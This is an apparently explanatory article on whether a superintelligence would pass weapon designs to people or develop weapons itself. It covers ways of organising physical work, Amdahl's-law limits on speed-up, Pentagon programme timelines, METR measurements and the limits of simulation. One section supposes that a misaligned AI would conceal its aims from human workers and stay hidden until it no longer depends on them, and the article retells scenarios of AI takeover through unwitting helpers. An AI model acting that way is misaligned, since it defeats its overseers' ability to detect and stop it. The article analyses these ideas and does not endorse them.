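# Would a superintelligence hand weapon designs to people or develop weapons itself?

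## What would it mean for a machine to devise a weapon?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including research and planning. Writers on AI and security often expect such a system to arm its owner, or itself, with weapons that no rival could match. This assumes both that the system could do weapons research faster than human scientists and that somebody or something would turn the research into working hardware. The first could be true without the second, because research alone doesn't produce hardware. A system could outthink every weapons laboratory in the world and still be unable to make a bolt unless a machinist worked from its drawing, or it controlled a lathe and someone supplied the steel. Whether it would hand weapon designs to people or develop weapons itself therefore depends on who does the physical work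 at each step and, separately, on who gives the orders.

The usual definitions of superintelligence leave this open. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain of interest, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses nearly the same wording. Neither definition mentions factories, robots or materials. Bostrom also allows for a narrower "engineering superintelligence", which would vastly outperform the best human engineers but might be unremarkable at everything else. He is unsure whether such a narrow system could lead in technology, because it might need wider abilities to understand what its users want, predict how a design will behave in use, deal with unexpected faults and procure materials.

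### From idea to usable weapon

A weapon goes through six stages of development: basic science, design, prototype, testing, production and fielding, which means delivery to forces that can use it. For a fighter aircraft, basic science supplies facts such as how air flows over a wing near the speed of sound, or how long an alloy keeps its strength at the temperature inside a jet engine. In the design stage, engineers choose the shape, weight, engine and electronics, and produce drawings, software and a parts list. Workers then build a prototype. Testing starts on the ground, where technicians bend a wing until it breaks, and continues in the air, where pilots fly a little faster and higher each time. Engineers often have to revise the design after seeing the results. Production needs a plant, trained staff and a long chain of suppliers. Fielding needs pilots, mechanics, fuel, spare parts,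 runways and commanders who know what the aircraft is good for.

Every stage involves thinking, and design is mostly thinking. The other stages have physical bottlenecks, which are steps whose pace depends on materials, machines, experiments or construction, however fast the thinking is. For example, a rig that tests a wing under the loads of thousands of flights has to apply those loads one after another. A cleverer engineer might find a way to need fewer tests, but she can't make the metal fatigue sooner. It therefore helps to define the research speed-up narrowly, as how many times faster a result arrives than it would with human researchers using the same equipment. This separates the effect of better thinking from that of a bigger laboratory.

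A workforce also has tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and by working beside others, and that written plans do not fully convey. A welder who has joined titanium for ten years has some of it, and so does a test pilot who feels that a control is sluggish before the instruments show it.

Designing a weapon can take only a small share of the people in a weapons programme. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, is the standard example of a weapon invented by scientists, and it brought a very large share of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos. But it employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Bostrom notes that the vast majority were construction workers or building operators. A superintelligence in 1943 might have replaced the physicists and still needed most of the other workers. This is weak evidence about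 the future, since a better designer might have found a route that needed fewer builders.

Bostrom brings up the number to show that the scientists and engineers who made the bomb did not control it. They answered to the military, which answered to the government, which was ultimately accountable to American voters. Identifying a weapon's builders therefore doesn't establish who directed the work.

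### Four arrangements

A superintelligence could relate in several ways to the people and machines that do the physical work, and four of these cover the cases in the literature.

1. The adviser gives full plans to people who know what they are building. They do everything else, from ordering parts to flying the tests.
2. The director has people do separate pieces of the work under its detailed, continuous instruction, which is what AI-directed human labour means. The workers need not know what the pieces add up to.
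3. The controller runs automated laboratories and factories. People still supply them and repair them.
4. The self-sufficient system needs no one. It can maintain and expand its own hardware, power and supply chains without any human work.

In the case of the fighter, an adviser sends drawings to an aircraft company, whose engineers check them and whose managers decide whether to go ahead. A director might have a dozen workshops each make one component, explaining each cut to the machinists through an earpiece. A controller operates the machine tools and assembly robots itself, while drivers deliver the titanium and electricians replace burnt-out motors. A self-sufficient system would also need the titanium mine, the power station, and the plants that make its own chips. That is far more than the aircraft itself requires, and it is easy to overlook in descriptions of a "fully automated" arms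 factory.

The arrangements differ in what people can find out and what they can stop. Engineers who receive a complete plan from an adviser can study it and refuse to build it. A machinist working for a director can refuse to make only his own piece, and may have no reason to. People who supply a controller may understand nothing about its output, but they can stop deliveries. A self-sufficient system needs nothing from people, so they would have to use force to stop it.

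One programme may use more than one arrangement. Human engineers might approve a design and then hand production to a controller, or a system might direct people for a year while they build the automated plant that replaces them. Bostrom describes several ways a system that begins as software could get results in the physical world. It could take control of robots and automated laboratories, persuade people to do physical work for it, or earn money online and buy services. Taking over the robots would make it a controller, while paying or persuading people would make it a director, or an adviser if they knew what the work was for.

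Two kinds of rapid growth could change which arrangement is available. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production caused by automated factories and robots building more of themselves. Both are usually measured by doubling time, the time a quantity such as the number of robots takes to double. An intelligence explosion could happen largely inside existing data centres and produce an enormously capable system that was still only an adviser, because there would be no more robots than before. To become self-sufficient, the system would need more machinery, which may have a very different doubling time from AI ability.

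### Whom the system serves

A system that serves a state or a company could use its owner's resources. A large state already has engineers, arsenals and soldiers, and a rich company can hire most of what it lacks. Such a system would ordinarily hand its designs to people, and its owner would choose automated factories to save time or money, or to keep the work secret.

A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, would need people for the physical work, but those people might notice what it was doing and shut it down. It would therefore have reason to conceal the purpose of the work, which favours the director's arrangement, and to want machines that could replace people. It might also wait until it had those machines before acting openly, because a system that still depends on human electricians would put itself at risk by fighting them.

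Bostrom writes that a project controlling the first superintelligence has access to a great source of power, but that the system itself holds this power more directly and might assert itself against the project and everyone else. Whether the project or the system holds the power may matter little to rival governments. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state endangers its peers whether it loses control of a very capable AI or keeps it, and they expect rivals to threaten sabotage in either case.

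Forecasters also disagree about whether a superintelligence's operators could keep it under control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" believe the first actor to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" believe humanity will lose control of the system and die out or permanently lose its power. These two groups largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but not about control. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the rest, so much of the argument about weapons does not arise for them.

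An observer could not always tell whether an AI was advising people or developing weapons itself. In the discussion under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI serving as "strategic advisor" to one of them and somehow ending up in charge. To an outsider, the AI would appear to be only an adviser, since humans would command the armies and run the factories throughout. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was more doubtful in the same thread. He thought AI seemed better suited to productive work than to war, which requires large investments in personnel and equipment, and that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize the world's resources. He made an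 exception for a fast and unexpected jump in ability. His point applies mostly to companies and misaligned systems, which, unlike states, start without an army.

### How the idea developed

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument before anyone applied it to weapons. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) described a machine good enough to design a better machine. He said an "explosion" would follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and he thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

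Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that the machines would design low-grade robots to do physical work. People would give the robots orders, but the robots' "brains" would probably be in the main machines and communicate with the bodies continually. Good had thus already separated commanding the robots from controlling their hardware. He also saw a danger of conflict between rival machines and wanted a single one, under the United Nations. (He guessed the date would be 1978.) An editor's note at the end of the essay objected that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

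The best-known statement is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man" and predicts that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. This definition, like later ones, covers only intellectual activity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, built on Good's 1965 definition, which opens his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. From about 2001 he warned that an AI improving itself might surpass humans within days or hours. In one of his scenarios, which Bostrom retells, a system with little more than an internet connection first acts in the physical world through commercial services and a single helper who does not understand the purpose, then builds its own production equipment. The scenario depends on his view that nanotechnology,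 machinery built at the scale of molecules, could be developed mostly by calculation. If he is right, a system could go from directing one person to needing nobody, without having to run an ordinary factory. Bostrom accepts the general lesson that "a superintelligence's power resides in its brain, not its hands," though he warns against fixating on the details.

Bostrom also explicitly linked research to force. He lists six "superpowers", including technology research, which he describes as skill in designing and modelling advanced technologies and the paths to developing them. He gives "creation of powerful military force" as one of its strategic uses. A system has a superpower only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. The entry leaves out the prototypes, testing and production that come between modelling and military force,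 but elsewhere he accounts for these steps with the helpers, robots and purchased services described above.

The term decisive strategic advantage also comes from Bostrom. In his book, an actor has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom treats whether the actor would then use its lead to suppress competitors as a separate question, but later writers sometimes merge the two. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, would count an advantage as decisive only if the actor has both the ability and a plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A weapon that a democracy would never fire can therefore be a decisive advantage under Bostrom's definition but not under pimpale's.

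Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the argument to a policy audience in 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* claims that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and an unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness* says this would happen through a massive acceleration of all fields of science and technology. Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991 as a precedent for what a technological lead can do. In the passages that Amadori and colleagues quote from him, he expects that armies without superintelligence would be hopelessly behind within years, and that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He makes the interceptors conditional on an industrial explosion. This is a large condition, because research could supply a better interceptor, but only production on an enormous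 scale would supply thousands per missile.

Critics, as pimpale reports, argue that a "wonderweapon" may require large amounts of power, physical experiments and other slow or costly inputs as well as intelligence. They also argue that the armed forces may struggle to fit the weapon into what they already have, and that it may not work when first used in the field.

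## How much would faster thinking speed up weapons development?

Critics object that a "wonderweapon" may need slow physical work as well as intelligence. A short calculation can estimate how much that work would limit the speedup. The result depends on the share of a programme's time spent thinking, and on whether better thinking would also reduce the amount of building and testing. Most of the disagreement is about this effect on building and testing.

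### Speed, copies and better ideas

A superintelligence could outdo a human laboratory by thinking faster, by running many copies of itself at once, or by having better ideas. Speed shortens each thinking task, and copies let more of these tasks run at the same time. Better ideas can change how much work is needed, including the work of building and testing hardware.

In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist Sam Harris gives a much-quoted estimate of how fast an AI could think. He imagines an AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He reasons that because electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, the machine should think about a million times faster than the people who built it and do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. A million weeks is about 19,000 years,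 so the multiplication is right apart from some rounding.

The step from circuits to thoughts is an assumption. How long a thought takes depends on the speed of each operation, but also on how many operations the thought needs and how many of them have to happen in order. If a program needs a thousand times more successive operations than a brain does, it loses a factor of a thousand. Harris also counts only intellectual work. A mind running at his speed could do 19,000 years of thinking while a wind tunnel ran for one week, and at the end it would have one week of wind-tunnel data. His further claim, that a six-month lead over rivals would amount to 500,000 years, comes from the same multiplication and has the same limit. It is still a lead of only six months in testing and production. (Harris does add that such a machine could design other machines to do any physical work, but he gives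 no time for building them.)

Anyone who can run one such system can run more if they have enough computing hardware. But a thousand copies help less than a thousandfold increase in speed. One researcher working a thousand times faster can finish a thousand years of reasoning in a year, even if every step depends on the one before. A thousand researchers at ordinary speed can't do this because they can't work on dependent steps at the same time. Even when they can divide the work, they duplicate some of it and spend time keeping one another informed. Copies of a single AI might coordinate better than people do, but they might also share blind spots and try the same ideas.

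Economists often model the diminishing returns from adding researchers by assuming that effective research effort grows as $N^{\lambda}$, where $N$ is the number of researchers and $\lambda$ is less than 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a thousand times as many researchers produce about 32 times the effort, and matching a hundredfold gain in speed takes ten thousand times as many. The 0.5 is only illustrative, and the result is very sensitive to it. The same thousandfold increase gives about 8 times the effort if $\lambda$ is 0.3, and about 126 times if it is 0.7.

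Published estimates mostly concern whole economies. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the exponent in a standard model of how technology improves:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{-\phi} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $I$ is the amount of research input, and $\phi$ describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. For technology to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so $A$ must rise in proportion to $I^{\lambda/\phi}$. Erdil and Besiroglu draw on estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and their results imply that $\lambda/\phi$ is about 0.32. At that value, a thousand times more research input would eventually raise the level of technology about ninefold. This suggests that returns to extra researchers fall off steeply, though an economy over several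 decades is a poor model of one weapons laboratory. The ratio also combines the diminishing returns from working in parallel with the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so it isn't an estimate of $\lambda$ alone.

Copies do much better when the attempts are independent and each one can be checked quickly. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares two ways of looking for a new code-breaking algorithm. Half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, might at best produce one promising idea a year, for over a million dollars. On the same rough figures, AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. A state could afford to run the agents even if each attempt had only a tiny fraction of the human team's chance of success. In such a search, a thousand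 copies should reach the first success about a thousand times sooner, which makes the exponent close to 1. But this only works where a computer can do the checking, and nobody can check a thousand new jet engines in a few minutes.

Better ideas are harder to measure than faster thinking. Generous and colleagues cite evidence from a study by Sourati and Evans about discoveries that combine knowledge from different fields. When the researchers who have the knowledge needed for a materials discovery are several acquaintances apart, that distance slows the discovery by more than 50% on average, and in some cases by more than a decade. A single system familiar with all the fields would not have this problem. Faster thinking or more researchers would not solve it, since a thousand very fast metallurgists could all lack the same fact from chemistry.

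### What the physical work does to the total

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. It takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was interested in how much a computer gains from extra processors, but it applies to any job with a part that speeds up and a part that doesn't:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In this formula, $p$ is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes, and $S$ is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

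A ten-year weapons programme might involve four years of thinking and six years of physical work, so that $p = 0.4$. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks. The programme then takes 6.04 years, an overall speed-up of 1.66. If the physical work also takes half as long, the programme takes 3.04 years, a speed-up of 3.3.

| Thinking | Physical work | Total time | Speed-up |
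|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed (4 years) | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 times faster | 6 years | 6.4 years | 1.56 |
| 100 times faster | 6 years | 6.04 years | 1.66 |
| 1,000,000 times faster | 6 years | 6.00 years | 1.67 |
| 100 times faster | 3 years | 3.04 years | 3.3 |
| 100 times faster | 1 year | 1.04 years | 9.6 |

At Harris's millionfold speed, the four years of thinking would take about two minutes, but the programme would still take six years. Going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed would save only 13 days, while cutting the physical work by a tenth would save about seven months.

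The split between four years and six is also illustrative, and a different split would change the maximum speed-up. Infinitely fast thinking would make the programme ten times faster if thinking took nine of the ten years, but only 1.25 times faster if it took two. People who disagree about the speed-up may therefore be disagreeing about $p$, which surely varies a lot between, say, military software and a submarine.

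The formula also leaves out some features of real programmes. Engineers design one component while technicians test another, and where the two already overlap, faster design saves less time than the formula predicts. Programmes also lose time to budgets, approvals and changes of mind, which the formula doesn't count as either thinking or physical work. An AI could write a budget request in seconds, but it would still have to wait for the legislature to vote. Both of these reduce the speed-up, but better thinking can also increase it by reducing the amount of physical work, which the formula treats as fixed.

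### How better thinking shortens the physical part

Faster thinking could speed up weapons development most directly by helping developers run fewer tests and choose them better. Suppose an aircraft keeps failing and one of 64 parts is to blame. Technicians who replace the parts one at a time will need about 32 tests on average. If they can replace half the parts at once, see whether the fault goes away, and keep halving the group that contains the faulty part, they will need six. Each test takes as long as before. Real faults are seldom this simple, but the example shows how a better plan can cut the number of tests by a factor of five without new equipment. An engineer with a good enough theory of the failure might pick the right part on the first try.

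Running tests in parallel also helps. Twelve month-long tests take a year on one rig but a month on twelve, provided no test depends on another's result. This requires twelve rigs and usually twelve things to test, so most of the gain comes from a bigger laboratory, not from faster research in the narrow sense. Thinking helps to identify in advance which tests are independent. Parallel testing is also wasteful, because engineers run some tests that earlier results would have shown to be unnecessary.

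A designer can also choose a simpler weapon. A missile that uses an engine already in production, an alloy suppliers already make, and parts with generous tolerances may take years less to develop, though it usually performs somewhat worse. Human engineers know this, but a much better designer might give up less performance for the same simplicity. It might also get the design right earlier, so workers don't have to tear out and rebuild finished work.

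These methods could plausibly cut the physical work by half or more, but they can't eliminate it unless calculation can replace experiments altogether, which is a separate question. I. J. Good's machines and Bostrom's superintelligence are supposed to be far better than any human engineer, so it would be odd to assume they would run the same tests in the same order. But a tenfold speedup of the example programme would require cutting testing, tooling and construction by more than 80% overall.

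### How long weapons take now

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). For the major programmes among them, the average time from programme start to delivery, when some military units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it, has risen to just over 12 years. The 43 programmes that have already delivered took about 11 years on average. GAO expects the 12-year figure to rise further, partly because it leaves out six programmes that have no new delivery date, and partly because several others have postponed tests and production decisions without moving their final date.

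These totals can't supply a value for $p$, because they don't separate thinking from physical work. GAO attributes the delays to immature technology, software deficiencies, poor test results, and requirements that officials fix years in advance and then cannot easily change. A superintelligence should be good at solving some of these problems. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new control system for GPS satellites, much of it software, before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling the programme in late 2025. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years of changes to the design. A much better designer would probably have saved a lot of time on both, including time that shipyard workers spent on a ship whose drawings kept changing.

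The evidence on simpler weapons is mixed. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, which programmes should complete within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it did so with immature technologies, and GAO found that such programmes struggled to deliver anything usable in time. The F-15EX fighter, an updated version of an old aircraft, entered with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. A superintelligent planner would presumably avoid putting immature technology into a programme with a five-year deadline. But the weapons that would give one side an overwhelming lead mostly depend on new technology, so the faster route would suit them less well than it suited the F-15EX.

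For the largest systems, construction alone takes many years. Generous and colleagues note that the United States formally began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. GAO reports that the submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date. Generous and colleagues say defence planning relies on two clocks, one for military development and one for scientific progress, and they expect AI to make the two diverge. Faster science could even lengthen a programme if it kept producing better designs during construction and planners kept stopping work to adopt them.

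Small drones in the war in Ukraine are near the other extreme. Makers there change radios, software and airframes within weeks or months, as each side learns to jam the other's drones. The drones are cheap and use commercial parts, nobody is on board, and a unit at the front can try out a change almost as soon as it arrives. These are mostly changes to an existing weapon, so they aren't directly comparable with a 12-year programme. Amdahl's law still applies. If a redesign takes six weeks, two of them spent thinking, instant thinking would cut it to four. But a side that completes each redesign in four weeks while its enemy takes six will gain a little with every round, so even a modest speed-up could add up.

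### Laboratories, ranges and factories as the scarce inputs

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, uses this reasoning to advise planners in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He describes weapons development as a cycle that starts with observations from the battlefield and then goes through much the same stages as the fighter aircraft did. Trained human intelligence is currently the scarcest input at every step, he writes, but it would become plentiful if someone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do anything a person can do with a laptop and an internet connection. The scarce inputs would then be laboratories, test ranges, production lines and networks for collecting data from combat. Countries with plenty of these would get the most out of their AI, while others would have brilliant designs that they couldn't build.

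Lavelle wants the United States to build this capacity before AGI arrives. He recommends factories that can switch rapidly from one design to another, and steady orders for cheap, short-lived weapons to keep the factories busy and the arsenal up to date. He would pay for some of this by moving money out of maintenance. He also wants every aircraft, patrol and submarine to send its data home by satellite, because without data from the front an AI will solve the wrong problems. He gives the example of the P-51 Mustang in the Second World War. After pilots reported that its range and its performance at altitude were poor, engineers fitted the Merlin engine, which greatly improved the plane.

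The economic logic is sound and close to what Amdahl's law implies. Once thinking takes almost no time, nearly all the remaining gains come from the physical work. Two states with equally good AI would then differ mainly in how fast they could build and test. But the essay offers no measurements, and Lavelle's suggestion that the tempo of military innovation could go from decades to "mere weeks" seems inconsistent with the rest of the argument. To cut the ten-year programme above to four weeks, its six years of physical work would have to shrink almost eightyfold. Flexible factories and more test ranges seem unlikely to achieve that for anything much bigger than a drone.

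He is also writing about human-level AI. A superintelligence that chose its tests much better might need fewer test ranges than a data centre full of human-level geniuses, so the shortage of ranges he predicts could be milder. He expects factory work to stay slow partly because today's general-purpose robots are clumsy, and growing robot production could change that too.

### What AI does to the pace of research today

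Some measurements now exist of how much AI speeds up research, nearly all of them from software. Software is a favourable case because the experiments run on a computer and a test may take seconds. Even there, Amdahl's law limits the gain. If coding were a third of the work behind a software release, and AI made coding three times faster, the release would be ready only about 1.3 times as fast.

The most detailed study of AI research itself is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the AI company Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview staff for eleven weeks. According to the conclusions quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March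 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The number is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the argument on trust.

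METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is close to Anthropic's public statement in August that the gain from AI was large but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the unpublished version of the company's report had a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic's statement also came about two months before METR's estimate, so the two may not conflict.

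Individual researchers report far larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. But one would expect some gap between 12 and 2 even if every employee were right, because people speed up their own tasks while the company still has to wait for training runs to finish and for managers to decide what to do next.

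A twofold pace also reflects AI at a stage when it mostly works as an assistant. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident, and it warned of a significant risk that progress would accelerate further. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. If he is right, $s$ could soon become very large. That alone would not change the physical share of a weapons programme. AI companies can run more experiments by adding computers to a data centre, but a missile programme needs test ranges and missiles.

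Other evidence from 2026 suggests a slower trend. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model in a public contest. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that only two of the models made real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people achieve a 1% improvement for about $2,500. Newer models may do better. The result fits the pattern of diminishing returns, since people had made the easy improvements before the AI models started.

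METR's other well-known measure is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It was about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A few months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of what METR's tasks can measure (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). A 16-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing about two days' programming. We can't convert this into a speed-up, because someone has to find out which half of the results are wrong.

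The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts like METR's overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal work. At a stricter standard of 80% success, the length of tasks that OpenAI's AI could handle grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons also differ from weapons work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every task automatically, and no task involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource, and in few would a single mistake have serious consequences. A flight-test campaign differs from METR's tasks in all these ways. The test range has other customers, there may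 be only two prototypes, and one mistake can destroy an aircraft that took a year to build.

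## Could calculation replace experiments?

Amdahl's law limits the speed-up of a weapons programme only while some of the work is physical. If a superintelligence could calculate how an untried device would behave, engineers could skip most of the prototypes and tests and go almost straight to production. Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a strong version of this idea since 2008. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he claims that a powerful enough mind would have little difficulty becoming independent of human infrastructure. His usual example is a superintelligence that starts with an internet connection, develops working nanotechnology and kills everyone before anybody can react.

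Yudkowsky offers this example as a lower bound, since a smarter mind might think of something better. The example leaves very little room for trial and error. He writes that failing to build nanotechnology a million times would be too expensive, so a system that succeeded would have to apply what it had learned from other tasks.

Calculation can replace the experiments only if known physics covers everything that matters to the device and published data fills in whatever theory leaves open. The calculation must also be feasible on computers the system can use, and the device must work when somebody first builds it, or very soon after. Few critics dispute the physics. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay written against Yudkowsky's example, accepts that the standard model, physicists' theory of the known particles and of every force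 except gravity, probably describes a nanomachine as precisely as anyone would need. Its objections concern the data, the calculation and the first build.

### How much can a mind learn from little data?

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about a human race with an average IQ of 140. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, at one bit per second. After about seven weeks people have 4,194,304 bits, which seem to encode a picture, and they study it for ten years before the next picture arrives. By the third picture they understand fairly well how objects move in the senders' universe. The senders think far more slowly than humans and aren't very bright, and humanity eventually outwits them.

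Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. It would be seriously considering the theory, though perhaps not as its leading one.

The mathematics allows for a lot. One bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. If there are $N$ equally likely theories, and each of $k$ bits rules out half of those still standing, the number left is

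$$\frac{N}{2^k}$$

so 20 bits are enough to pick one theory out of a million. Real data seldom comes close to this limit. A bit is worth nothing if it repeats earlier information, or if it has no connection with the thing one wants to know. Yudkowsky states both conditions himself, but he thinks the limit is so far above human performance that nobody should take comfort from it.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replied that the falling apple doesn't contain the necessary information. The first few frames would rule out a great many possible worlds, and might show that objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate as they fall. After that each frame adds less, and the two-thousandth adds almost nothing. The frames also fit many laws equally well. The apple might fall because masses attract each other, because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force,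 or because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

Two apples that fall side by side without moving towards each other even look like evidence against Newton, who held that all masses attract. The attraction is real, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. To measure gravity between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. titotal concludes that somebody has to isolate the variable with the right equipment, and that no amount of intelligence makes up for an observation nobody has made. (The photographs of an apple and some grass in titotal's post turn out to be computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.)

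Yudkowsky only claimed that the machine would consider relativity, and titotal acknowledges that one could read him this way. But a system can't build much with the right theory if it is only one of many candidates. The people in Yudkowsky's story have the same problem, because two quite different theories fit their first picture and they can't tell which is right until the second arrives.

A real system would have read most of what people have published, including Cavendish's results, so it wouldn't start from three frames. One commenter under *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* suggests that people need constant experiments largely because they make so many reasoning mistakes. A mind that made far fewer might combine thousands of weak clues from the literature into a firm conclusion, and it could check its methods by predicting published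 results. This seems right, and it would make experiments unnecessary wherever existing data already implies the answer. It helps much less where that data has little bearing on the question. The essay argues that nanomachines are such a case, because nobody has studied the parts in isolation or watched them interact.

Calculation is harder for weapons because governments keep many of the most useful measurements secret. A government could give these to a system working for it, but a misaligned system might have to work without them.

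*AGI Ruin* also cites AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. This is good evidence that a machine can outperform people, but Go is unusual because a computer can reproduce the game perfectly. A simulation of a jet engine is only as accurate as its model of the engine, and someone has to check how accurate that model is.

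### Why exact simulation is so expensive

The standard model's equations are known, but solving them is another matter. For chemistry and materials, physicists use a simpler equation that describes the electrons in a substance by a single mathematical object, the wave function. It gives a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. Each electron has three coordinates, so $N$ electrons have $3N$. If a program records only ten positions along each coordinate, which is very coarse, it has to store

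$$10^{3N}$$

numbers. That is a thousand numbers for one electron and a million for two. A water molecule has ten electrons and needs $10^{30}$, far more than all the world's computers could hold. Chemists have much cleverer ways of storing the wave function than a plain grid, but in general the cost of every known exact method still grows roughly exponentially with the number of electrons.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory, which replaces the wave function with the density of electrons at each point in space. The density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are. The time a standard calculation takes grows with about the cube of the system's size, so doubling the number of atoms makes it about eight times longer. The results are uncertain because nobody knows the exact formula that turns the density into an energy. The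 formulas in use work well for many stable molecules and solids, but they are less reliable when bonds break, when molecules attract each other only weakly, and in some magnetic materials. A more accurate family of methods takes time that grows with the seventh power of the size, so doubling the system makes the calculation 128 times longer.

Even when computing time grows only with the cube of the number of atoms, it seriously limits calculations on molecular machinery. A ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins, has more than 100,000 atoms. If a calculation on 100 atoms takes an hour, the same method needs a billion hours for 100,000 atoms, or more than 100,000 years on the same computer.

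Programs that treat atoms as balls joined by springs need far less computing and can handle millions of atoms, but researchers first have to fit the springs to experiments or to more accurate calculations. Each step of the simulation covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so simulating a thousandth of a second takes about a trillion steps. Each step depends on the one before, so a thousand copies of the AI would not finish the simulation any sooner.

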